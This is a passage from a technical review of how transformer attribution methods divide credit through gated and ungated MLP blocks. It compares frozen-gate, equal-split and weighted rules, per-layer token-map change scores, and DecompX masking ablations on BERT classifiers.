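For S = 1, this gives a μ of 0.45, so A would get 0.66 and B 0.80 in the first example. The gate gets slightly more than half because SiLU's output rises slowly at first, then faster. μ also changes with the gate's pre-activation. It is 0.63 at S = −1 and 0.92 at S = −2, and by S = −3 it exceeds 1, which makes the gate's share negative. Integrated gradients can therefore give a definite answer for SwiGLU, but that answer differs from both the frozen gate and the equal split, and getting it requires extending the derivation to a function of two sums.

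### Freezing the gate

The rule that freezes the gate is older than SwiGLU. According to Arras and colleagues, researchers proposed it under the name "signal-take-all" for recurrent neural networks, which also multiply signals by gates. The rule assigns all of a product's relevance to the factor that carries the signal and none to the gate. *XAI for Transformers* applies the same idea to the attention weights, which it calls gating terms.

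Golden also freezes the gate, but to obtain the linear maps of whole language models described earlier. In a SwiGLU block, his method detaches the entire factor SiLU(W_G · h), so the gradient flows only through W_U · h. The method works on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models without changing their weights or outputs. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the matrix for each input token is 3,072 × 3,072. The method can also produce the linear map of a single layer or MLP block.

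The small reconstruction error reported earlier, about one part in a million, is sometimes the main argument for this kind of map, but it doesn't favour freezing the gate over the other rules. For one neuron, the linear map is a row of numbers that gives the neuron's output when multiplied by h. With w_U and w_G as the neuron's rows in the two matrices, this row is

μ · SiLU(S) · w_U + (1 − μ) · sigmoid(S) · v · w_G

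It gives SiLU(S) · v when multiplied by h, for any μ. An equal split would therefore reconstruct the output just as accurately, but the matrices and token contributions would be different, and the dominant directions might be too.

Freezing the gate has two practical advantages. It treats an MLP neuron the way most decomposition methods treat an attention head, as a fixed multiplier applied to varying content. It also removes the need to choose between the ratio rule, the tangent rule and Shapley values, because the method never divides the activation function's output among tokens. It divides only the value, which is a plain sum of token contributions, so the split is exact.

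The main objection to freezing the gate is that the division into "gate" and "content" isn't always meaningful. When S is large and positive, SiLU(S) is almost equal to S, so the neuron computes roughly S · v, in which the two factors play the same role. If both are 5, the output is 24.8, and freezing the gate assigns all of it to the tokens that supplied v. Swapping the two matrices would give an almost identical neuron, but the rule would then assign all of the output to the tokens that supplied S. The rule is easier to defend when the gate mainly switches the neuron on and off.

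A frozen gate can also reverse a contribution's sign. If the gate's pre-activation is −1, the gate is −0.27, and a token that contributes 2 to the value gets −0.54. This is correct for the frozen network, but it cannot happen under the ratio rule for an ungated neuron, because the multiplier there is never negative.

### Splitting the product equally

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, splits the relevance of every product equally between its factors. Arras and colleagues explain that if a neuron computes a · b and its output has relevance R, then a and b each receive R/2. They note that researchers had already used a similar rule for a modified type of recurrent network.

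One way to justify the equal split is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there. AttnLRP's rules come from a framework called deep Taylor decomposition, according to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025). At the actual inputs, the slope of a · b with respect to a is b, and its slope with respect to b is a. Multiplying each slope by its input gives a · b twice, which is double the output, so the expansion must include a constant of −a · b. Dividing this constant evenly leaves each input with half of a · b. The expansion explains why something has to be subtracted, but subtracting it evenly is a choice.

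Without a correction, gradient times input overcounts the output of a gated MLP. In the first example, with the gate's ratio frozen, A gets 1.46 through the value and B gets 1.46 through the gate, so the total is twice the actual output. If one gated block fed directly into another with no residual connection, the total would be four times the output, because each product doubles it. Residual connections reduce the effect in a real model, since part of the signal bypasses each block.

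Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, give this "spurious doubling" as their reason for the equal split, which they call the half-rule. Arras and colleagues show that it needs only a small change to the forward pass. The code replaces the product a · b with

0.5 · (a · b) + [0.5 · (a · b)] detached

The value stays the same, but the gradient is halved. In the first example, A's gradient is then 0.5 × 0.731, and multiplying by 2 gives A a contribution of 0.73. B's gradient is 0.5 × 0.731 × 2, which also gives 0.73, provided sigmoid(S) is detached too. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, this version ran about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

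Later work has kept the half-rule for the MLP block but not always for attention. AttnLRP also gives half of each attention product to the attention weights and passes it through the softmax to the queries and keys. Jafari and colleagues instead freeze the attention weights and apply the half-rule only to gated MLPs. Both treatments preserve the total, but freezing attention while halving the gated MLP product is not fully consistent, because an attention weight times a value vector is also a product of two quantities that depend on the input. Jafari and colleagues explain that correlations between these quantities can break conservation if both are left free, but that is as good a reason to halve the attention product as to freeze the weights.

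*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses the half-rule, in a study of how consistently methods find circuits, the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. For gated MLPs, it first replaces the gate's activation function with a separate rule, then keeps half of the product in the gradient and freezes the other half.

The tests of RelP provide little evidence about the half-rule itself. Jafari and colleagues compared their method with attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients. They used 100 prompts in which the model has to identify who receives an object, and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the actual effects of replacing internal values. Their most striking result is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. But GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so the half-rule played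 no part in that result. RelP also did better on Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which do have gated MLPs, but the experiment didn't include a version with a frozen gate.

### Choosing the weights in Layer-wise Target Propagation

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) leave μ adjustable. Their method, LTP, starts with the vector that the model uses to score the target word and passes it backward through the frozen network. At each gated neuron, it sends a fraction μ of the signal through W_U, which they call the content pathway, and 1 − μ through W_G, the control pathway. It then computes the token scores as in gradient times input.

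They use μ = 0.5 by default. They argue that the weights must add up to one to preserve the total, and that equal weights are the natural choice when nothing is known about the task. The appendix derives the gate pathway with the factor sigmoid(S) · v, as in the formula above, but the formula in the main text leaves out v. Implementing the main-text formula literally would give B 0.73 instead of 1.46 through the gate before weighting.

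LTP also splits the attention product, giving half of the signal to the value vectors and a quarter each to the queries and keys. The softmax step absorbs about 2.3% of the signal in each layer, so the method as a whole doesn't satisfy completeness, although its rule for the MLP block does. On 200 factual prompts, the normalized gap between the token scores and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input.

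### Neuron shares in DePass

*DePass* keeps each neuron's output fixed and divides it among the tokens with a softmax over their shares. It therefore doesn't need to divide the product of the gate and the value, but it still has to compute the shares. Hong and colleagues define the method for an ungated MLP and compute the shares from its single input matrix, which they also call W_U. However, their experiments use Llama and Qwen models, in which each neuron has two input matrices, and the method's defining equations don't specify which one sets the shares.

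In the first example, the ranking of A and B depends on whether the value or the gate sets the shares. If the value sets them, the softmax compares 2 with 0, so A gets 1.29 and B gets 0.17. If the gate sets them, the softmax compares 0 with 1, so A gets 0.39 and B gets 1.07. Both splits add up to 1.46. The same uncertainty applies to the experiment in which the softmax did better than two linear rules on Llama-2, since those rules also need a definition of each token's share.

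### Comparisons on the same model

Two studies compare treatments of the gate on the same gated models, but only one changes the gate rule separately from the attention rule.

Arras and colleagues compared LRP, which freezes attention weights and assigns all the relevance of a product to the signal, with AttnLRP, which splits products equally. They used about 29,000 samples of the earlier singular-or-plural verb task. A good explanation should rank the verb's subject highly. The scores below are the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranks the subject first scores 1.

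| Model | Gated MLP | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | no | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| BERT-large | no | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 small | no | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT-2 XL | no | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | yes | 0.533 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | yes | 0.622 | 0.764 |

AttnLRP has its largest advantage on the two gated models. This is consistent with the equal split helping, but AttnLRP also changes the treatment of attention. On BERT and GPT-2, which have no gate to split, the change in attention alone raises or lowers the score by up to 0.1. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families.

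Jantsch and colleagues ran a more direct test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied μ from 0 to 1 while keeping the attention weights of their method fixed, and measured the quality of the explanations on two tasks. For sentiment, they took 1,000 short film reviews, replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They also did the reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. The score is the area under the probability curve for keeping tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them, so higher is better. For the other task, identifying who receives an object, they ranked attention heads and MLP neurons instead of tokens and switched them off or on in the same way. Restoring only the most important components can raise the probability above its original level, so scores can exceed 100.

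| Weight on the value, μ | Sentiment, ranking tokens | Object recipient, ranking components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (value frozen) | 32.42 | 144.35 |
| 0.2 | 38.06 | 148.56 |
| 0.5 (equal split) | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 1 (gate frozen) | 26.15 | 45.04 |

Freezing the gate gives the lowest score on both tasks. The equal split scores close to the best setting for ranking tokens (38.88 at μ = 0.4) but far below the best for ranking components (153.37 at μ = 0.1, which puts 90% of the weight on the gate). Jantsch and colleagues recommend the equal split as a safe default and suggest that adjusting the weights to the task could improve results. The first column is the relevant one for token contributions.

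Their results in other settings show that the benefit of splitting the gate depends on how the method treats attention. They also tested a version that freezes the attention weights but splits the gate equally, and one that freezes both. With the rows above, this gives four combinations for each task.

| Task | Attention weights | Gate frozen | Product split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | frozen | 27.44 | 28.37 |
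| Sentiment | receive half | 26.15 | 38.26 |
| Object recipient | frozen | 30.04 | 29.14 |
| Object recipient | receive half | 45.04 | 87.74 |

With frozen attention weights, the gate rule changes the score by less than one point on either task, raising it on one and lowering it on the other. The large gains appear only when the method also passes credit through the attention weights. *DecompX*, the linear maps of Golden and RelP all freeze attention weights, so for methods like these the choice between freezing and splitting the gate may matter much less than the sweep over μ suggests. As the examples show, this choice can still change the scores of individual tokens, even if the average quality of the ranking stays about the same.

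These results come from a single run on one model, with no error bars. The balanced setting scores 38.26 on sentiment in this test but 30.17 in the paper's main comparison, which uses the same model and dataset, and Jantsch and colleagues do not explain the difference. This 8-point gap is larger than the differences between the settings from 0.2 to 0.6, so the best μ in that range cannot be determined from this test. The gap between the equal split and the frozen gate is larger, at 12 points.

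The same study compares LTP with *DePass* on factual prompts with five gated models. LTP scored higher on four of them (e.g. 28.1 against 16.3 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and lower on Qwen3-4B (15.8 against 20.5). The two methods treat attention differently as well as MLP neurons, so this comparison can't show which gate rule is better.

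## How much does one layer's token map change when its MLP is included?

In BERT-base, the MLP block reorders the entries of its layer's token map by 0.21 on average, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the old and new orders are unrelated. In GPT-2 the average is 0.15. Normalization reorders the map more than the MLP block does, and the rest of the layer cancels much of the MLP block's effect. These measurements come from Kobayashi and colleagues' paper on feed-forward blocks, which uses integrated gradients to divide each neuron's output among the tokens.

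### Four maps of the same layer

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed eleven versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They also analysed two models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and the 125-million-parameter OPT. The texts were 992 passages from Wikipedia and 872 sentences from the film reviews in SST-2.

Each entry in a map is the Euclidean length of a contribution vector. Each column represents a vector from the layer below. In every layer but the first, that vector already mixes information from several words.

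To separate the components, the researchers computed four maps per layer. Each map covers one more component than the previous one, in the order the model applies them.

| Map | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention block | Attention block |
| 2 | + MLP | + normalization |
| 3 | + residual connection | + MLP |
| 4 | + normalization | + residual connection |

The attention block here includes its own residual connection and normalization. The map that ends with the MLP describes only what the MLP block writes, before the residual connection adds the block's input back. In the two-token example from the first section, A's share of the summed lengths at B's position is 60% after the attention block, 13% in the MLP block's output and 37.5% after the residual connection. The drop from 60% to 13% therefore overstates how much the MLP block changes what the next layer receives.

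### The change score

To measure what a component does, Kobayashi and colleagues compare the map before it with the map after it:

change = 1 − ρ

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every number by its rank and then correlates the ranks. For m entries without ties, with d the difference between an entry's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m · (m² − 1))

The score is 0 if the order stays the same and 2 if it reverses completely. This example has five entries:

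| Token | Length before | Rank | Length after | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1 | 3.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1.8 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.6 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 and the change score is 0.2. Two of the ten pairs of tokens have swapped places, which is also a fraction of 0.2. In large maps, the score still roughly matches the fraction of pairs that swap places if the values before and after follow a joint normal distribution. Under that condition, a score of 0.21 means that about 20% of pairs swap places, and a score of 0.15 means about 17%.

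The score doesn't measure how far the values move, so an MLP block that doubled the largest entry and left the rest unchanged would score 0. A swap between two nearly equal entries near the bottom of the map counts as much as a swap at the top, so part of a score may come from tokens that contribute little.

These are the averages over all layers:

| Model | MLP block | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
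| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Normalization affects the order more than the MLP block does in both models, even though the only learned parameters it applies to the contributions are the 768 entries of the scale γ.

The scores of successive components do not sum to the total change in the map. If the MLP block swaps two tokens and the normalization swaps them back, both components have a positive score, but the layer's final map is the same as the map after attention. The 0.21 for BERT-base is therefore not the difference between an attention-only map and a map of the whole layer.

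### Which token pairs the MLP amplifies

The MLP block strengthens some kinds of token pairs more than others. For each layer, Kobayashi and colleagues collected the 50 pairs whose entries in the token map the block raised most, and one annotator sorted them into categories. Many were pieces of the same word or parts of a compound, such as "soap" and "opera".

A simpler explanation, that the block strengthens any two words that often appear together, accounts for very little of the amplification. The correlation between a pair's amplification and how strongly its words co-occur was only 0.06 to 0.14, and even 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

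The categories are less certain because there was only one annotator, so there is no way to check whether another person would have separated compounds from ordinary phrases in the same way. The 50 pairs per layer are also the ones with the largest increases, so they don't show what the block does to a typical pair.

Experiments on larger models support the finding about pieces of words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that language models assemble the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word (detokenization), and that this is a core part of their processing. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested which components do this in Llama 2 7B. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and split them in two, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". Near the end of the network, they measured how similar the vector at the last piece was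 to the vector for the unsplit word. Some splits worked well and others failed, so they copied internal values from successful runs into failed ones.

| Component copied (second layer) | Words with the same last piece ("poor", "error") | Words with the same first piece ("folder", "food") |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 53% of the gap closed | 1% |
| MLP output | smaller effect, at most 28% in any layer | 53% |

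Attention supplies the information that the last position lacks when the first pieces differ. When the last pieces differ, attention outputs nearly the same vector in both runs, and the MLP block determines whether the pieces combine into the right word. Zeroing the second layer's MLP output at the last piece lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. Doing so beyond the fourth layer left the similarity above 0.93.

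Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2. Their test excluded words that the tokenizer always splits, because these have no unsplit version for comparison. The test also changes internal vectors instead of dividing them among tokens, so it doesn't measure how much a token map would change. But it does show that the MLP block's work on pieces of words happens in the early layers and affects later computation.

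### How the residual connection hides the change

The MLP block adds its output to the vector that bypasses it through the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in most layers the bypassing vector is more than twice as long as the output.

Suppose the bypassing vector contains a contribution of length 6 from A and 4 from B, and the MLP block adds 1.5 for A and 3 for B. If all four contributions point in the same direction, the bypassing vector has length 10 and the block's output has length 4.5.

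| | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the MLP block | 6 | 4 | A |
| MLP block's output | 1.5 | 3 | B |
| Sum | 7.5 | 7 | A |

The MLP block reverses the order, and the residual connection restores it. The gap between the tokens narrows from 2 to 0.5, but a rank correlation doesn't reflect this.

An MLP output that is short compared with the residual vector may still contain long contributions from single tokens, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum. In the GELU example from the second section, A's contribution was 1.68, twice the neuron's output of 0.84.

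### How a few dimensions carry most of the change

Normalization cancels the MLP block's effect in a different way, by shrinking outlier dimensions. These are entries of the vectors in BERT and GPT-2 that take much larger values than the others and can dominate a Euclidean length. The MLP block changes them strongly, but their low weights in γ then shrink them.

This example has two dimensions, and the first is an outlier. It uses the weights γ = (0.1, 1) and leaves out the subtraction of the mean.

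| | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution after the MLP block | (1, 3) | (8, 1) | |
| Length | 3.2 | 8.1 | B |
| After multiplying by γ | (0.1, 3) | (0.8, 1) | |
| Length | 3.0 | 1.3 | A |
| Length without the first dimension | 3.0 | 1.0 | A |

B is first only because of the outlier dimension. Leaving that dimension out of the length gives the same order as the normalization does.

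When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions with the lowest normalization weights (about 8 of 768), the MLP block's change score fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. Over half of the measured effect in BERT-base, and over 80% of it in GPT-2, thus depends on those few dimensions.

They suggest that this cancellation may mean the layer does redundant work. Another possibility is that the change score counts changes that hardly matter to the rest of the network. In BERT, the second normalization comes right after the MLP block and its residual connection, so every later component receives the vector only after it has been rescaled. The length of the MLP block's raw output gives full weight to dimensions that every later component receives scaled down. If the score does count changes that hardly matter, 0.09 is the more relevant figure for BERT-base.

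The explanation for GPT-2 is slightly different because its normalization comes before the MLP block. The outlier dimensions are already small in the block's input, but the block adds its output to the running total, where they are large. Its largest effect on the map may be to undo the preceding normalization. Later blocks normalize the total again before processing it.

Busigin and Pinter's experiments give a reason not to treat the cancellation as proof that MLP blocks are redundant. If the second layer of Llama 2 completely cancelled its own MLP block's work, removing that work wouldn't lower the similarity to 0.78. But their test covers only one function of the early layers, and the change scores are averages over all of them.

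### What the measure leaves out

A vector's length has no sign, so the map cannot distinguish a token that supports the layer's output from one that opposes it. Length also depends on coordinates that the next component may barely use, such as the outlier dimensions.

One remedy is to measure the vector's length after applying the next component's input weights. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) multiply each component's output by the input matrix of a later MLP block, which gives the component's contribution to the neurons' pre-activations, and take the Euclidean length of the result. When the later component is an attention head, they use the spread of the attention scores instead, since adding the same number to all of a head's scores doesn't change its attention weights. They then removed components from the input of later MLP blocks and recorded how much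 worse the model predicted text. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between their score and this loss in prediction quality was 0.90 among components of the same layer. Across the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, the correlations for attention and MLP inputs ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

This is good evidence for length as a measure of importance, but it concerns the outputs of heads and MLP blocks, not the contributions of tokens. The length is also measured after multiplication by the block's own input matrix, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measure it before any later component has processed the vector.

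Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, measure how far a position's output vector moves from a baseline and use integrated gradients to divide that distance among the inputs. The scores therefore add up to the distance, and there is no need to add up the lengths of separate parts. They split each layer of BERT-base into an attention step and an MLP step and test on 1,700 sentences whether the two steps combined match a direct analysis of the whole layer. Changing the MLP step's baseline altered the mismatch by only about 0.001, while the attention step's baseline largely determined which versions did best. However, their MLP step gives credit to attention heads, not tokens, and they do not report how the map would look without the MLP step.

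The maps of Kobayashi and colleagues also have no column for the separate bias term. If an MLP block enlarges that term until it outweighs every token, the token map can look the same as before, so the change score does not measure how much of the vector the tokens account for.

Each map also covers only one layer, so a column in the map for layer 8 stands for the vector that layer 7 produced at a position, not for the word at that position. The reorderings in successive layers could reinforce each other or cancel out, and the per-layer averages can't show which happens.

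### Evidence from larger models

The largest next-word models in the study have about 120 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody seems to have published the same change score for a model with billions of parameters. One obstacle may be that the researchers only promised the code for the MLP analysis "soon" on their code page, *Implementations for 3 papers introducing to analyze Transformers using vector norms*. The other is that most recent models use gated MLPs, so anyone repeating the analysis would first have to decide how to divide the credit between the gate and the value, and the change score would depend on that decision.

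Work on token maps for newer models has so far concentrated on attention. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) adapts ALTI and the 2021 method of Kobayashi and colleagues, both of which cover only the attention block, to Llama and Qwen. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) includes MLP blocks, but it sets every entry between different positions in their contribution matrix to zero because an MLP block handles each position separately. That is correct for the vectors entering the MLP block. However, each of those vectors already mixes several tokens, and the zeros hide any change in the balance between them.

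Several related measurements in larger models suggest that the residual connection dominates there too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each block's output with the length of the running total in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematics problems. The blocks' relative contribution was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The running total grows as each layer adds to it, while the blocks' outputs grow more slowly, so it is harder for later blocks to change the total's direction.

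They also measured the angle between each block's output and the running total. For much of the first half of the model, after the earliest layers, the outputs pointed partly against the total, so they tended to erase what was there. This is cancellation between a block and the layers before it, not between the parts of one layer. From the middle on, the outputs mostly strengthened the total.

However, a change in a token map can be small in length and still affect the output. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the model, the computations of later layers changed little, but the model's next-token predictions changed about as much as when they skipped earlier layers.

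*First Attentions Last* (2025) reports a similar pattern using centred kernel alignment, which measures how alike two sets of vectors are and has a maximum of 1. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the inputs of the MLP blocks had a similarity of 0.98 to one another, and the outputs 0.70. In CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters, the values were 0.99 and 0.80. The running total that the blocks take as input therefore changes slowly, even though their outputs are quite different. This is consistent with a dominant residual connection, but it doesn't show anything about individual tokens.

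Other evidence suggests that MLP blocks alter the relations between positions. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined maps of the covariance between tokens' vectors in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It measured the maps' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the values spread, before and after each block at a bottleneck layer. Attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average, and the MLP block lowered it by 6.6%. The two changes had opposite signs in all six combinations of model and dataset. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 1.3% to 10.6% for attention and from 1.7% to 12.9% for the MLP block, but neither includes zero. These percentages aren't comparable with the 0.21 and 0.15, because a covariance map shows how similar the vectors at two positions are, not how much one token contributed to another.

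In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *ADAG* (2026) traced the activity of MLP neurons back to the input tokens and found that in later layers most of the attribution went to the marker that opens every text. The marker carries no content, so *ADAG* excluded it. A change score for such a model would also have to account for the marker. If most of the total length is in the marker's column, the ranks of the other entries describe only the small remainder, and a high score could reflect changes among tokens that hardly contribute.

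## Do explanations predict the model's behaviour better when MLPs are included?

Explanations that cover the MLP block predicted the behaviour of BERT classifiers clearly better on three of four datasets and no better on the fourth. Researchers tested this by masking the tokens that each method ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. Tests on larger language models compare whole methods, so they cannot isolate the effect of including the MLP block.

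### How a masking test works

Suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive, and a method finds that "brilliant" adds 3 to the difference between the positive and negative logits, "acting" adds 0.5 and "tedious" subtracts 2.5. The difference is 1, which gives "positive" a probability of 73%. Assume for simplicity that masking a word only removes its contribution.

| Words masked | Logit difference | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
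|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% | |
| "brilliant" | −2 | 12% | 0.61 |
| "brilliant" and "acting" | −2.5 | 8% | 0.66 |
| "brilliant" and "tedious" | 0.5 | 62% | 0.11 |

A method that reports signed contributions masks "brilliant" first and "acting" second, for an average drop of 0.63 over the two steps. A method that reports only the size of each contribution masks "tedious" second, because its contribution has size 2.5 and that of "acting" has size 0.5. The average drop is then 0.36, even though every size is correct.

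AOPC is this average drop, computed over many texts. For each percentage K, Modarressi and colleagues calculate

AOPC(K) = average over texts of [ p(full text) − p(text with the top K% masked) ]

where p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. They then average over the percentages, and they measure the model's accuracy on the masked texts in the same way. In the reverse test they mask the lowest-ranked tokens, and a good method should then leave both the probability and the accuracy almost unchanged. Many papers call the test that removes the top tokens "comprehensiveness" and the test that keeps only the top tokens "sufficiency".

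Their third measure is how well a new BERT model predicts the labels after training on only the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest (40% for tasks with two texts). The new model has learned to read these fragments, so they are not unusual inputs for it. However, its score shows whether the selected tokens carry enough information to find the label, not whether the original model relied on them.

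### DecompX on BERT and RoBERTa

Modarressi and colleagues used the same four BERT-base classifiers as in their test of biases. These are the AOPC scores for masking the top tokens:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the MLP block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
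| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX does best on every dataset. It also does best on the other two measures, although its lead is smaller after retraining. Models trained on DecompX's selections scored 92.20 on SST-2 and 66.34 on HateXplain, compared with 88.30 and 64.67 for ALTI's selections.

The reverse test gives the same ranking of the methods. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest in SST-2, the model's accuracy fell by 2.64% from its original 92.89%. It fell by 7.34% with the best vector-based alternative and by 15.6% with the best gradient-based one.

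The accuracy on masked texts shows how much DecompX gains from the signs of its scores. On SST-2, which has two classes, masking DecompX's top tokens lowered average accuracy to 40.80%, which is worse than guessing, so the model must often have switched to the wrong class. This would be expected if masking removes the words that support the prediction and leaves those that oppose it, as in the review example. Masking ALTI's top tokens lowered accuracy only to 57.65%.

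The other methods in this comparison all rank tokens by unsigned scores. GlobEnc and ALTI produce only positive scores, and for the gradient methods Modarressi and colleagues used the length of each token's vector as its score. Summing the vector's entries instead would have kept the signs for gradient times input. In the frozen network, that signed version gives exactly the same scores as DecompX without biases. The comparison therefore leaves out the method closest to DecompX, and some of DecompX's lead may come from its signs rather than its treatment of the MLP block.

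Modarressi and colleagues repeated the test on RoBERTa-base for SST-2 and MNLI. They conclude that DecompX does consistently better across models. However, they report the RoBERTa results only as curves and did not repeat the ablations on that model. They did not have the resources to test models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2.

### Leaving the MLP block out of DecompX

Modarressi and colleagues ran an ablation study of DecompX, removing the MLP block and the classification head one at a time.

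| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, complete method | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| AOPC, without the MLP block | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| AOPC, without the head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| Accuracy, complete method | 40.80% | 32.64% | 57.50% | 38.71% |
| Accuracy, without the MLP block | 53.05% | 40.22% | 55.97% | 41.24% |
| Accuracy, without the head | 69.93% | 39.80% | 61.83% | 45.31% |

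Without the MLP block, AOPC falls by 0.133 on SST-2, 0.102 on MNLI and 0.066 on HateXplain. The paper gives no error bars, but these drops are several times larger than the effect of leaving out biases, which changes AOPC by at most 0.016.

On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, leaving the MLP block out of the explanation lowers AOPC by only 0.001. It also lowers accuracy on the masked texts from 57.50% to 55.97%, a slight improvement, since lower is better. Modarressi and colleagues do not explain this. The classifier may mostly compare words in the question with words in the sentence, which attention heads would do, but nobody has tested that for this model. All the methods also have similar scores on QNLI, so the test may separate good rankings from mediocre ones less well than on the other datasets.

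Even without the MLP block, DecompX beats every other method in the earlier table. On SST-2, for example, it scores 0.494, compared with 0.416 for ALTI. The MLP block accounts for about 63% of DecompX's lead over the next-best method on SST-2, 82% on MNLI, 46% on HateXplain and almost none on QNLI. The rest must come from other differences between the methods.

The ablation also doesn't show why including the MLP block helps. Without the block, the method ignores how it reweights tokens, and the contributions no longer add up to the model's vectors. To separate these effects, one could divide the block's output in proportion to each token's share of the input vector. The contributions would then add up, but the block could no longer change the balance between tokens. If this version scored as well as DecompX, the gain would come from the contributions adding up, whereas if it scored as badly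 as the version without the MLP block, the gain would come from the reweighting.

### Why GlobEnc gains less from the MLP block

Modarressi and colleagues also added the MLP block to GlobEnc, which combines the layers by rollout. This raised AOPC by 0.019 on SST-2, 0.035 on MNLI, 0.012 on QNLI and 0.005 on HateXplain. These gains are small, but the accuracy and retraining measures also improved on all four datasets. The largest improvement was in the SST-2 retraining score, which rose from 72.36 to 79.01.

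The gain is probably so much smaller in GlobEnc than in DecompX because GlobEnc uses rollout. GlobEnc passes on only the length of each contribution vector, so it loses any change of direction the MLP block makes, while DecompX carries that change through to the classification head.

Comparing DecompX without the head to GlobEnc with the MLP block tests rollout more directly. Both use vector lengths as their final scores and cover the whole layer. They differ in how they pass contributions between layers and, to a lesser extent, in how they treat biases.

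| AOPC | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout (GlobEnc with the MLP block) | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| Full vectors (DecompX without the head) | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Passing on full vectors is better than rollout on three datasets, by 0.026 to 0.058, and worse on SST-2, by 0.038. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that rollout loses information. This fits the arithmetic argument, but keeping the vectors seems to help only modestly if one measures their length at the end. On SST-2, ALTI scores 0.416, better than both versions, although it uses rollout and leaves out the MLP block.

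### What the classification head contributes

Removing the classification head costs more AOPC than removing the MLP block on all four datasets. On SST-2 the loss is 0.339, and DecompX falls below every rival method. But this ablation changes more than one thing. Without the head there are no class scores, so Modarressi and colleagues rank the tokens by the length of their contribution to the final vector. This removes:

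- the signs, so a word that opposes the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it,
- the link to a particular class, and
- the weights that determine how much each direction of the vector matters.

In the review example, losing the signs alone lowered the average drop from 0.63 to 0.36. One of the MNLI texts shows the effect of losing the link to a class. The model predicted that one sentence follows from the other, and earlier vector-based methods gave high scores to the words "or bolted". DecompX showed that these words mattered for the contradiction label, not for the predicted one.

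An easy way to test how much of the loss comes from the signs would be to keep the head and rank the tokens by the absolute value of their class scores. Modarressi and colleagues do not report this version, so the 0.339 is the combined effect of all three changes. Their conclusion that an explanation is incomplete without the head is reasonable, since the head is part of the model, but the experiment doesn't show that the head's arithmetic matters more than the MLP block's.

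### DePass on larger models

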